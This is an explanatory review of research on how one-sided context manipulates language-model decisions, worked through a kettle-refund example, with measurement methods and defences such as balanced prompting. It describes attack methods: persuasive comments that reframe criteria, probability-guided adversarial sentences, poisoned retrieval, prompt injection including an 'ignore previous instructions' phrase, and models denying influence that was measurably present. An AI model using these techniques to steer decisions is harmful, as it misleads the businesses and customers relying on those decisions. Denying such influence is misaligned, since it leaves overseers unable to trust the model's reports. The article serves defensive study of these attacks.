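# Balanced prompting and other defences against one-sided context in model decisions, and how their effects are measured

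## What is context-driven manipulation of a decision?

Companies use language models to make small decisions inside software, such as whether to approve a refund, which team should get a support ticket, or whether an automated agent may run a command. The model picks from a fixed list of options after reading whatever text the software supplies, and some of that text comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Context-driven manipulation occurs when such text changes the model's decision without giving a legitimate reason to change it. One of several defences is balanced prompting, a loose name for showing a model both sides of a case or asking it to weigh them fairly.

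### How context reaches the choice

A language model uses all the text in its input to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. When a question has fixed options, only the probabilities of those options matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had models answer "A" or "B", added up the probabilities of every spelling of each letter, and averaged over both orders of the options. The probability of choosing A is its share of the combined probability, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If "A" gets 0.06 and "B" gets 0.02, the model chooses A with probability 0.75.

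A typed decision model takes a description of a case and a question in a fixed form, and returns only a probability, an option or a score. The best-known one is Jev, which TypeSafe announced on 15 September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev chooses among options, scores a case against a rubric, or estimates whether a statement is true. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) count any probability above 0.5 as a yes to a yes-or-no question.

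Context means everything in the input besides the question and the options, including records, retrieved documents, comments and earlier turns of a conversation. All of it reaches the model as text, even labels such as "external comment", so nothing guarantees that the model will give a comment less weight than an official record. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) write the probability of an action as p(a | s, A), where A is the fixed list of actions and s is the text describing the situation. An outsider who edits part of that text changes s to s′, which can change the probabilities even though the list and the user's task stay the same. Whether the decision also changes depends on the starting probabilities. For example, a rise of 0.10 in the probability of a refund changes the decision if it goes from 0.45 to 0.55, but not if it goes from 0.25 to 0.35.

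### A refund request

Suppose an online shop lets a model approve or refuse refunds. The model reads three things:

- The order record. A courier delivered a kettle on 3 March, and the customer asked for a refund on 11 April, 39 days later. There is no report of a fault.
- The policy. The shop refunds any item if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, and refunds an item that was faulty on arrival if the customer asks within a year.
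- A comment from the customer, who argues only for approval.

The right answer is to refuse, based on the record and the policy alone. Whether the customer's comment should change that answer depends on what it says.

He might add a relevant fact, such as that the kettle leaked the first time he filled it. If that is true, the clause on faulty goods applies, the shop owes him the money, and approval is the correct response to better information. But he gains by making the claim, so a sensible shop would have its repair desk confirm the leak first. Wang and colleagues count a change in a decision as legitimate only if it rests on a fact from a source with authority to supply it.

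He might instead offer a persuasive reading of facts the shop already has. He argues that thirty days must mean thirty working days. Any 39 calendar days include fewer than thirty working days, so on this reading he asked in time.

Wang and colleagues tested how often arguments of this kind change a model's decisions. They had one model write outside comments that reinterpreted a fact, added a step of reasoning, reframed the criterion or made a wrong option look better supported, while a separate model removed any comment that stated a new fact. The comments overturned 75 of the 216 decisions that Jev had got right, or 34.7%. The rate for five other typed models was between 47% and 67%. The comments flipped about two thirds of Jev's correct answers on questions that called for an overall judgment of a long story, and roughly a fifth on the other two benchmarks. Reframing the criterion worked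 best, and a comment can do this when, for example, a policy leaves "days" undefined.

An argument can be good even if it adds no new facts. If the model miscounted the days and the customer pointed this out, the decision should change. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only decisions that were already correct. That is fine for an experiment, but a shop doesn't know in advance which of its decisions are correct.

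Context can also apply social pressure. A customer seeking a refund might write that all his friends got their money back, that a decent shop would pay, and that a refusal would ruin his week. None of this bears on when the item was delivered or whether it was faulty. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added cues of this sort to forced choices in five model families, using emotional appeals, stated preferences, survey claims, vague rumours and appeals to what a helpful assistant would do. They also tried role-play and slanted worked examples. Across three benchmarks, the cues moved choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1 to 2.5 points when the same prompt was run again without a cue.

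A cue sometimes moves a decision in the opposite direction from the one its writer intended, which is known as backfire. In a task about which group of people to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects that Blandfort and colleagues measured ran against the cue. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in personal disputes from Reddit. When they added a line in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 1.9 points. A customer's pleading may therefore hurt his own case, and a refusal caused by that pleading is as much a manipulation as an approval would be.

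What other people think is sometimes evidence. A shop learns something about the kettle if ten customers report the same leak, but not if ten customers think that shops should be generous.

Finally, the comment might contain a command telling the system to approve the refund. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A customer has no authority over the shop's software, so the command should not affect the decision, and it has very little effect on Jev. Wu and Lim rebuilt 510 test cases in which a tool's output carried a malicious instruction. The instruction raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.043 on average, but Jev chose that action in only 9 cases (1.8%). Adding a phrase that told the model to ignore its previous instructions reduced this rate to zero. Even an attacker who could see the probabilities and adjust the text raised the rate only to 3.5%.

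The 1.8% rate for commands and the 34.7% rate for arguments are not directly comparable, because the two experiments used different tasks, and Wang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success while Wu and Lim required one particular action. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a filter for commands leaves most of the problem in place, at least for this model. Both papers are preprints that tested a single version of Jev, and their results on commands may not carry over to chat models that write free text.

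Pressure can also come from the choice of what the model reads, even when none of the text addresses the decision. In *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, a single-author preprint on four open models, Usman (2026) held the final question fixed and varied only which posts a model saw over the ten preceding turns, and in what order. In the shop, the equivalent would be someone giving the system only past tickets that ended in a refund to read first, all of which could be genuine.

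### The defences in outline

"Balanced prompting" has no settled definition. It can mean a balanced question, a balanced context or a balanced instruction, and these differ enough that we can infer little about one from evidence for another. Developers can also use warnings, criterion anchors, training and provenance checks. In the refund case, these defences would work as follows.

- A balanced question favours no answer in its wording, or asks for the case on each side. The shop would ask whether the policy calls for approval or refusal, and for the best reason for each, instead of asking whether this customer deserves his money back.
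- A balanced context places material for each option in the input together. Next to the customer's message the shop would put a short note on why the request falls outside the policy.
- A balanced instruction directs the model to accept sound information and resist unsound information, so that a confirmed leak would count and a plea would not.
- A warning marks some of the text as untrusted, biased or manipulative. Here it would tell the model that the comment comes from someone who wants the refund.
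- A criterion anchor names the criteria on which the decision must rest: calendar days since delivery, and whether the kettle was faulty on arrival.
- Training changes the model itself. A developer would train it on many refund cases, with and without one-sided comments, and reward it for giving the same answer when the facts are the same.
- A provenance check relies on a record of where each piece of text came from and what that source may change. The shop would run the decision again without the customer's message and hold back any approval that appears only when the message is there.

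With every prompt-based defence on this list, the model still reads the text that puts pressure on it, so the defence works only as well as the model handles that text. A provenance check avoids this problem by removing the text, but it would also hold back an approval that the customer had won by pointing out a real mistake. Wang and colleagues concede this about their own version and suggest sending such comments through an authorised reviewer.

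### Evidence from retrieval and moral judgment

Typed decision models are new, and one could suspect that the trouble is peculiar to them. Two other lines of work suggest otherwise.

In *The Illusion of Choice*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. They both planted poisoned sources and instructed the model, in its system prompt, to reframe what it retrieved. People and AI agents then used the system to make decisions in a synthetic setting with known right answers. The manipulation reduced accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents.

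These numbers are upper ends, and the design does not separate the effect of the slanted documents from that of the instruction to slant them, so one-sided context alone might have a smaller effect. The other results in *The Illusion of Choice* matter as much for designing a defence. Only 60% of the people exposed to the manipulation recognised it after the researchers disclosed it. Agents corrected their initial decisions after new evidence far more often than people did (93% against 40%), but they also raised more false alarms about manipulation (48% against 30%). An agent in the shop could therefore readily accept proof of a leak and still suspect many honest customers.

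The work on moral judgment is closer to the refund case because its added text contains no instruction. Shaw and colleagues collected 60 "moral distractors", short stories and pictures with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant tone and no bearing on the question. A model might read about a foul smell and then choose between helping a hit-and-run victim and ignoring him. In clear-cut scenarios like this one, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, more than 30 percentage points less likely to make the rule-following choice.

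That headline figure compares an unpleasant story with no story at all, and in this model pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most a little over 10 points in any of the four models. Much of the effect may therefore come from putting any extra text in front of the question. GPT-4.1, the largest model in the test, showed no reliable shift when it judged other people's everyday behaviour. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help, and in two model families the effect grew.

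Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give another reason to treat such numbers with care. They had four models judge 2,939 disputes and then altered versions of them, for about 129,000 judgments in all. Persuasive additions flipped 10.8% of verdicts, but the models also gave a different verdict on 8.3% of disputes when nothing had changed, so the persuasion added little on average. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Most of the instability was in disputes without a clear culprit. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

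In the studies described so far, the added text was mostly meant to be irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, chose details that people do treat as relevant. For their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, they modified 302 dilemmas by spelling out the benefit of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested shifted towards breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 points. Models that initially kept to the rules more firmly shifted about as much as the rest.

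Those shifts are not necessarily errors. A survey of 132 people found that human judgments moved in the same direction, though people responded most to family ties and most models responded most to the stated benefits. Sauter and Schirmer do not treat sensitivity to context as a defect in itself. They argue that a legal system might need less of it and a personal assistant more. A measured shift shows that context had an effect, but people still have to decide whether that kind of context should affect the decision.

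### Why ignoring the context is not a solution

A respectable argument for ignoring outsiders altogether fits the customer's pleading well but not the leak. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. A rational receiver ignores cheap talk when the sender's interests diverge far enough from the receiver's, and Wang and colleagues build their provenance check on this result. The argument fits the leak badly because a shop can inspect a kettle, and because the customer's message may be the only place where the leak is mentioned.

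Suppose two customers have identical order records, both 39 days after delivery, but one kettle leaked on arrival and the other works. A model that ignores comments refuses both refunds. Customers can't manipulate it, but it wrongly turns away the one with the broken kettle, an error called over-refusal in studies that measure the drawbacks of defences. A model that accepts every comment as true refunds anyone who mentions a leak. The shop needs a report of a leak to have some effect, if only to send the case to the repair desk, while the argument about working days should have none. Customers enter both in the same box on the form.

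## How is the effect of context measured?

The simplest way to measure how a customer's comment affects a refund decision is to run the case many times with and without the comment and compare the approval rates. But a rise in approvals could come from the customer's argument or just from the extra text, since even neutral stories shifted the decisions of one of the models that Shaw and colleagues tested. Testing a comment that argues for approval also doesn't show how the model would react to an equally forceful comment against it.

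### The direction-flipped audit

Blandfort and colleagues run each choice with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue reworded to favour option B. In their triage task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death. One version adds a line saying that the user would personally prefer to save young people, and another names old people instead. Both cued versions include any effect of the extra length or of making an appeal at all, so a difference between them comes from the direction of the cue.

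Let f_0(d) be the share of answers that choose option d when there is no cue, and f_d(d) the share when a cue favours d. The shift in the choice rate is

Δ_d = f_d(d) − f_0(d)

Steerability uses odds instead of shares. An option that the model chooses 80% of the time has odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. Steerability towards d is the change in the natural logarithm of those odds:

s(d) = ln[f_d(d) / (1 − f_d(d))] − ln[f_0(d) / (1 − f_0(d))]

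If s(d) is positive, the model moved in the direction of the cue, and if it is negative, the model moved the opposite way. Asymmetry is s(B) − s(A), and a positive value means that the model is easier to push towards B.

Blandfort and colleagues give an example with invented numbers, where A is saving the young and B is saving the old:

| Version | Chooses young (A) | Chooses old (B) |
|---|---|---|
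| No cue | 60% | 40% |
| Cue towards young | 80% | 20% |
| Cue towards old | 55% | 45% |

The shifts are 20 percentage points towards the young and 5 towards the old. Steerability towards the young is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 1.386 − 0.405 = 0.98. Towards the old it is ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.201 + 0.405 = 0.20. The asymmetry is 0.20 − 0.98 = −0.78, so the model is much easier to push towards the young, which cannot be inferred from its starting rate of 60%.

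Log-odds are useful because a change of one percentage point matters more near 0% or 100%. A move from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, while the four-point move from 95% to 99% is 1.65, because it cuts the exceptions from one in twenty to one in a hundred. Percentage points are more useful to a shop that wants to know how many refunds it will pay wrongly, while log-odds are better for comparing cues across models that start from very different rates. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers add half an answer to each count before taking the ratio.

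The researchers ran the audit on three benchmarks. The triage task pairs groups of one to ten people that differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. The researchers ran each comparison eight times and reversed the order of the options in half of the runs, so that a tendency to answer "A" would cancel out. BBQ is a published set of questions about social stereotypes. Each question follows a short story about two people and asks, for example, which of them was not comfortable using a phone. The chosen stories support neither answer, and the researchers removed the option "unknown" to force a choice. DailyDilemmas contains everyday problems, such as whether to play an important match while injured. In this benchmark, the cues favoured a value, such as courage, and the model had to work out which option matched that value.

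The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning before the answer. The seven kinds of cue ranged from an emotional appeal to three worked examples that all favoured one side.

### What the audit found

| | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift in choice rate (points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Drift between repeated baselines (points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
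| Apparently neutral conditions with significant asymmetry | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| The same, after correction for multiple tests | 43.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Significant effects that backfired | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The drift row comes from running the prompts without a cue a second time. Models answer with some randomness, so an average that ignores the direction of each shift will be above zero even if the cues do nothing. The cues shifted choices 5 to 14 times as much as this drift. Leaving out the worked examples and the role-play hardly changes the results. Single sentences in the user's message then produce mean shifts of 13.0, 19.3 and 15.4 points.

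Some effects are much larger than the average. On BBQ questions that ask which person did something good, DeepSeek without reasoning picked the old person 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would do changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on whom the sentence named.

The asymmetry rows cover conditions in which the model looked impartial without a cue. A condition is one model judging one pair of groups under one kind of cue, and the researchers call it neutral if the uncued choice rate is not significantly different from 50%. In about 40% of the neutral conditions on triage and BBQ, the cue worked significantly better in one direction than in the other. For example, Grok without reasoning saved men and women about equally often. This did not change when it was told that it was a man, but it saved the women in 99% of cases when told that it was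 a woman.

Failing to detect a bias doesn't show that there is none, and a condition with few answers could pass as neutral by chance. But stricter definitions of neutrality gave similar rates, so such cases can't explain much of the result. The correction for multiple tests matters more, because with hundreds of comparisons, some will look significant by chance. On BBQ, the correction removes about a quarter of the asymmetries.

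An asymmetry can also be favourable, when context weakens a stereotype more than it strengthens it. In BBQ questions that ask which person did something bad, the models picked the low-income person 68% of the time. A cue towards the high-income person lowered this to 49%, while a cue towards the low-income person raised it only to 71%. A single bias score of 68% would not reveal this difference.

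The strength of a model's bias without cues explains only about 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry, and the direction of the relationship is less certain. The audit's main text reports correlations of −0.37 on BBQ (models were easier to steer away from stronger preferences), −0.36 on DailyDilemmas, and +0.26 on triage. But an appendix gives 0.07 for DailyDilemmas and describes no clear trend on triage, so only the BBQ result looks reliable.

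### Backfires and denials

Backfires came mostly from particular models. Three quarters of the significant effects on GPT-5.2 without reasoning ran against the cue, on both triage and BBQ, while DeepSeek had almost none. The backfire rate also varied with the kind of cue, but not consistently across tasks. Mentions of a survey backfired in 30.9% of significant cases on triage and in 1.8% on BBQ. The 17.7% in the table is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a plea to another model will backfire.

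On triage, cues that pushed a model away from its existing preference backfired about twice as often as cues that pushed it further toward that preference (26.1% against 13.1%). This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct a biased model by adding a sentence to the prompt, because the sentence is most likely to backfire when there is a bias to correct.

How rare backfires are on DailyDilemmas depends partly on how they are counted. The 0.2% figure is the share of whole conditions that backfired, with each condition averaged over many dilemmas. In individual dilemmas, the cue turned the model away from the favoured option in 3.8% of the cases where the model had already chosen it, and towards that option in 24.7% of the cases where it had not. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so a small shift in the choice rate can hide many changed decisions. The count by dilemma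 is the relevant one for a customer, who cares about his own decision, but it is noisier because some of the 3.8% would have flipped on a rerun without the cue.

After a sample of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and whether the attempt had worked. A second model sorted the replies. In 78% of the trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model correctly identified the cue and denied that it had any effect. DeepSeek was an exception on triage, where it admitted the effect in 92% of its replies for the few backfires it had.

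The 78% is not the share of denials that were false, because a backfire shows up over many runs, and in any one of them the model might have made the same choice anyway. In a small pilot on emergency medicine, GPT-5.2 put patients arriving on foot from a bus station ahead of those from a private ambulance in 47% of runs. A note that the chief of emergency medicine preferred the ambulance patients raised this share to 88%. Presumably, more than half of the runs in that 88% would have gone the same way without the note, so a denial in one of them could be accurate. But a model that gives the same denial in nearly every run must be wrong in many of them. Asking the model whether a comment swayed it therefore cannot replace running the case without the comment.

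A second pilot shows why the flipped version is worth running. GPT-5.2 had to recommend which of two queues of visa applicants to process first, and it chose applicants linked to a Christian parish over applicants linked to an Islamic centre 89% of the time. This fell to 11% with a note that the office had usually put the parish applicants first, and rose to 98% with a note that it had usually put the Islamic centre's applicants first. Someone who tested only the second note might conclude that the model ignores precedent and favours Christians. The result with the first note rules that out, because the model then went against both precedent and the Christian applicants. Each pilot pooled only 35 comparisons from a single model, the one most prone to backfires, with reasoning switched off, so the pilots illustrate the problem but don't estimate how common it is.

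### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning weakened the steering effect of social pressure (a user's preference, an emotional appeal or a role) by an average of 65% on triage and by between 5% and 26% on BBQ. It more than tripled the effect of worked examples on both benchmarks, with gains of 223% and 251%. Overall, reasoning made the models less sensitive to context on triage, but it made three out of four more sensitive on BBQ.

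The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. They tended to discount pleas on principle but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. When the examples favoured the rich, DeepSeek inferred that the task was to put rich people first. In the shop, reasoning might therefore help a model resist a customer who begs, but do harm if someone slips a series of approved refunds into the context.

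One problem with the figures for worked examples is that the formulas use only valid answers, and models sometimes refuse to give one. Qwen with reasoning failed to answer in 61.3% of trials when the examples favoured the rich, compared with 14.6% when they favoured the poor. A choice rate computed from the remaining 38.7% of trials may be a poor guide to how the model would behave if it had to choose every time. Blandfort and colleagues discard invalid answers but report how many there were. Any study of chat models needs to report at least this number, since refusing to choose who dies may be the best answer available.

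### When is a flip an error?

None of these results show that a decision got worse. People don't agree on whom to save, and the stories in BBQ give no evidence for either person. Researchers need cases with a known answer to count errors.

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) used 700 such questions from seven datasets, covering specialist knowledge, stories, legal arguments and the choice of the next software tool. They tested Jev and three open systems, keeping only the questions each system answered correctly, which left 508 for Jev and between 285 and 328 for each of the others. For each question, the target was the wrong option that the system already rated most likely. They then looked for short pieces of background text that would make the system choose the target when added. They left the original text, the question and the options unchanged, and the additions could not tell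 the system what to answer.

Their measure, the targeted flip rate, is the share of initially correct decisions that switch to the target after at least one of the tested additions. A switch to another wrong option does not count. With up to 64 additions per decision, the rate was 61.4% for Jev and between 64.9% and 73.2% for the other three.

Much of that rate comes from counting a decision as flipped if at least one attempt succeeds. A single neutral sentence flipped 2.2% of Jev's correct decisions to the target, and a single sentence written with the target in mind flipped 16.9%. Allowing up to 64 such sentences, the same limit as before, raised the rate to 48.0%, and using the system's probabilities to refine earlier attempts added the rest. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of flipping a decision, 64 attempts would flip 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73% of decisions. Real attempts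 on the same decision are not independent, and some decisions did not flip on any attempt.

The targeted flip rate describes what a persistent adversary can do if he can query the system dozens of times and see its probabilities. A fraud ring with a copy of the shop's model is closer to this situation than a customer who sends one message and sees only "approved" or "refused". The averages in the direction-flipped audit describe the effect of a fixed cue that nobody has tailored to the case, which is closer to that customer's situation.

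High initial confidence gave limited protection against flips. Among decisions where Jev initially gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.9, 45.5% flipped, compared with 87.6% of those that began below 0.7. In 45.1% of all 508 decisions, an addition gave the wrong target a probability of 0.7 or more. A shop that sends only uncertain decisions to its staff would miss many of these cases.

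False alarms can also come from decisions so close to the boundary that they flip without any change in context. Wang and colleagues found that repeating an identical query changed 1.4% of Jev's correct decisions. For their main results, they count a flip only if it clears the boundary by a margin, so on a yes-or-no question a wrong "yes" needs a probability of at least 0.6 instead of just over 0.5. In their attack LEVER, outside comments argue from facts already on record. Its rate is 34.7% with this margin, as given earlier, and 44.9% without it. They also reran each of the 75 successful cases five times, and 72 flipped every time.

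### Legitimate change

Added text may change which answer is right, as proof of a leak would in the kettle case, so knowing the right answer without that text is not enough to identify an error.

Wang and colleagues split a decision into a rule and facts. The question sets the rule, including its options and its criterion. The record supplies the facts, along with any later changes from an authorised source. The correct decision is the one the rule gives for those facts. They count a change of decision as legitimate if an authorised change of fact accounts for it, and as manipulation otherwise, even if it follows a true statement by the customer.

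If the added text comes from outsiders and contains no new fact, the rule and the facts are unchanged, so the correct decision stays the same. A model that was right at the start and then changes its decision is now wrong, so a test can count the change as an error without anyone judging the new decision on its merits. A new fact is any claim about the case that the record neither states nor strictly implies. The added text may include general knowledge and new readings of old facts.

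To apply the test, Wang and colleagues gave every successful attack to a separate language model that had played no part in producing any of them. It looked for new facts, contradictions of the record, changes to the question, commands and claims of authority. Raw success counts every flip that meets the attack's own standard, and effective success counts only those in which this check found nothing. They applied it to LEVER and to their own rerun of the JevOut attack, on three datasets:

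| Attack on Jev | Raw success | Effective success |
|---|---|---|
| JevOut, all three datasets | 125 of 221 (56.6%) | 24 of 221 (10.9%) |
| LEVER, all three datasets | 75 of 216 (34.7%) | 65 of 216 (30.1%) |
| JevOut, long stories only | 40 of 67 (59.7%) | 2 of 67 (3.0%) |
| LEVER, long stories only | 44 of 67 (65.7%) | 40 of 67 (59.7%) |

JevOut looks much stronger than LEVER, but removing the flips that came with new facts, which were 99 of JevOut's 125, reverses the ranking. The rows for long stories are the fairest comparison, because there Jev was given the same questions in the same format under both attacks. On film reviews, JevOut posed a choice among five options and flipped 60 of 61 decisions, while LEVER had to move a score on a scale. Without the film reviews, the raw rates are nearly equal, at 65 of 160 for JevOut and 64 of 158 for LEVER, but the effective rates are 7.5% and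 35.4%.

Xu and colleagues told the model that wrote JevOut's additions that it could invent specific facts, and it did. The 10.9% is the share of decisions for which it happened not to, so it would still be unfair to call this JevOut's success rate under a ban on new facts. With a ban from the start, the model might have found other ways, although an experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this is hard. When they kept their ban but replaced their four kinds of argument with a general request to be persuasive, flips fell from 21 to 5 in a set of 59 decisions.

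The definition and the measure are also in some tension. Under the definition, a flip caused by an outsider's new fact counts as manipulation because the outsider had no authority to supply it. Effective success excludes such flips because the new decision might be right if the fact were true. JevOut makes this tension worse by placing its sentences inside the record without a label, where Jev cannot distinguish them from the shop's own data. A model that relies on its own record after such a change is arguably deciding a different case rather than being misled by an argument.

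The rule-and-facts test also has a weakness, because it assumes that the question fixes a single correct reading of the rule. If a policy says only "thirty days", a customer who argues that this means working days may have a reasonable argument, and a flip in his favour is not clearly an error. Comments that reframe the criterion made up 62% of LEVER's single-comment successes. Wang and colleagues accept that some readers will see these comments as edits to the question. They reran the attack without that kind of argument, and it still flipped 15 of 58 decisions, compared with 20 before. The difference was not statistically significant, so most of the attack's effect does not seem to depend on reframing the criterion.

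### Two audits with different answers

Xu and colleagues had already asked three annotators to check 250 successful additions mixed with 100 unsuccessful ones. The annotators did not know which additions had succeeded or which wrong option was the target. A majority of them found 229 of the 250 successful additions (91.6%) acceptable, and the rate for the unsuccessful ones was about the same. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with an effective rate of 10.9%.

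In the later audit by Wang and colleagues, two graduate students read 30 randomly chosen successes from the rerun of JevOut. Only 13 passed when rejecting an addition required both students, and 4 passed when one objection was enough. For LEVER, all 30 passed under the first rule and 27 under the second.

Most of the gap comes from differences in what the annotators had to judge. Annotators in the JevOut study decided whether an addition fitted naturally, whether the original answer was still the only correct one, and whether the text introduced decisive evidence for a different answer. Other new facts were allowed. The two students in the later study rejected an addition if it contained any new fact about the case, however trivial, and both flagged a new fact in 17 of the 30 additions. The samples also differed. The first covered four systems and seven datasets, while the second covered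 only Jev and three datasets.

Suppose someone adds to the kettle record that the customer bought the kettle as a wedding present. This fact is new but has no bearing on the policy. If adding it changes the model's refusal to an approval, the model has made a mistake. The JevOut criteria count that mistake, but effective success excludes it.

Suppose the addition is that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour, who handed it over ten days later. The customer had the kettle for only 29 days before he asked for a refund, so whether he is in time depends on what "delivery" means. Annotators could disagree about whether refusal is still correct. A ban on new facts avoids this question, while the JevOut criteria leave it to the annotators' judgment.

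It is unclear how well people can make that judgment. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The JevOut annotators reached 0.79 on whether the original answer was still correct. The two students reached 0.78 on whether a text added a new fact, but only 0.08 on whether it would change the correct decision. After Wang and colleagues clarified the instructions and had the students label everything again, the lower score rose to 0.14. Part of the explanation may be that kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, but the JevOut annotators also gave mostly the same answers and still reached 0.79.

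The two criteria suggest that the attack caused errors in between 10.9% and about 52% of Jev's correct decisions. The upper figure assumes that 91.6% of the flips in the rerun were errors, as the JevOut annotators' verdicts would imply. The lower figure counts only flips without new facts. The real figure depends on how many of the invented facts were like the wedding present and how many were like the neighbour, which nobody has counted.

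The stricter count is safer for testing a defence. A defence that prevents a flip after the neighbour's story may have blocked a legitimate correction, and a raw flip rate would count that as a success. But the stricter count includes only decisions that were initially right, so a model that ignores all context still gets a perfect score. Measuring the harm from ignoring context requires separate tests with valid corrections.

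## Does showing the model both sides help?

A shop worried about one-sided comments could ask its model a fairer question, or show it the other side's case alongside the comments. In the most direct test of showing both sides, giving the model equal numbers of documents for each side removed most of the slant that planted documents had caused, though some remained when the planted documents were most numerous. The test's questions had no agreed answers, so it measured only how neutral the model's answers were. There is much less evidence that showing both sides makes decisions more accurate.

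### Uses of the name

Few works use the term "balanced prompting", and its meaning varies among them. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) use it for an instruction to models that write multiple-choice quizzes. These models tend to put the correct answer in certain positions (often A for Llama models, and B or C for Gemini models), so the instruction tells them to spread correct answers about evenly over A to D. Larger models and those that reason first followed it well, but smaller ones had difficulty. The task doesn't involve weighing evidence, so the results are no guide to refund decisions.

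*Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), a report from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, recommends "balanced prompts" that present the same financial information both positively and negatively. These are close to a balanced question. The balanced system prompt in DuET-PD, a test built on persuasive dialogues, differs from both because it tells the model how to treat arguments but supplies no material for either side.

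### Balanced questions

Asking a model for only one side can change its answer a lot. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt stated a belief and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half also asked the model to focus on evidence either for or against the belief.

Every prompt had a mirror image, so a model that ignored these requests would still give the requested side's answer 50% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 58.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Stating a belief without such a request had much less effect, with models siding with the user in 47.3% to 56.5% of answers. Only Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano were clearly above half. A higher reasoning setting barely changed either result.

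The requests also changed answers to factual questions. Asked about the angles of a triangle, models gave the requested answer 75% of the time. A model that always answered correctly would do so 50% of the time, and one that always followed the request would do so 100% of the time. So about a quarter of the answers were wrong, assuming that the models erred only when the request conflicted with the fact. Some models defended the wrong answer by citing curved surfaces, where a triangle's angles don't add up to 180 degrees.

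Part of this may be because the model was following instructions rather than being persuaded, since a model told to challenge a belief could reasonably think it was being asked to argue the other side. Adas and colleagues also did not test a prompt that asked for evidence on both sides. Their results are a good reason not to ask a model for the best grounds to refuse a customer and then accept its verdict, but they don't show that asking for both sides would fix the problem.

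CFA Institute's case study comes closer to testing a fix. The researchers gave nine OpenAI models 900 prompts each, covering ten investment scenarios. The prompts described identical financial information either positively or negatively. This framing affected judgments of client retention and drawdown (an investment's fall from its peak) most strongly and consistently. Rewriting the prompts by hand to include both perspectives reduced the effect the most, while defining framing bias in the prompt did little. Using a separate model to detect and restructure slanted prompts also worked in most cases, but no better than rewriting them by hand.

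If a prompt says that a fund kept 90% of its clients, the balanced version adds that the fund lost 10%. Both statements express the same fact, so the second can't mislead the model about the evidence. This makes restating a fact both ways safer than adding a new argument. However, the case study covers only one company's models, and it measured success by whether the two framings led to similar evaluations, which could both be wrong.

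*DeFrame* (2026) applies the same idea to social bias by introducing the alternative framing before the model answers. This substantially reduced both the bias and the gap between framings, which existing debiasing prompts had not reliably removed. Each extra step made answers more stable but required more computation.

Whether a claim is written in the first or third person may matter too. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed more with first-person claims than with third-person ones. A shop could therefore change "I believe I am owed a refund" to "the customer believes he is owed a refund" before the model reads it. Such changes are easy to make, but they leave the customer's arguments in place.

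### Arguments under a neutral question

MillStone is a benchmark that keeps the question neutral and changes only the arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, took 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand human-written arguments. They put each issue to the models in six neutral wordings, 15 times each, under four conditions:

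- no arguments
- arguments for one side only
- three arguments for one side and one for the other
- equal numbers of arguments for both sides

Five models answered on all the issues, and four more answered on the ten where the first five disagreed most. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025 and include Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

The models' answers generally shifted toward the arguments they were given, roughly in proportion to each side's share. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues when given no arguments. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and 93.3% of the time when given three arguments for and one against.

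A single opposing argument could also cancel the effect of all the others. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, it opposed the law in 100% of its answers. In the 3:1 condition, with one argument for the law, that share fell to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

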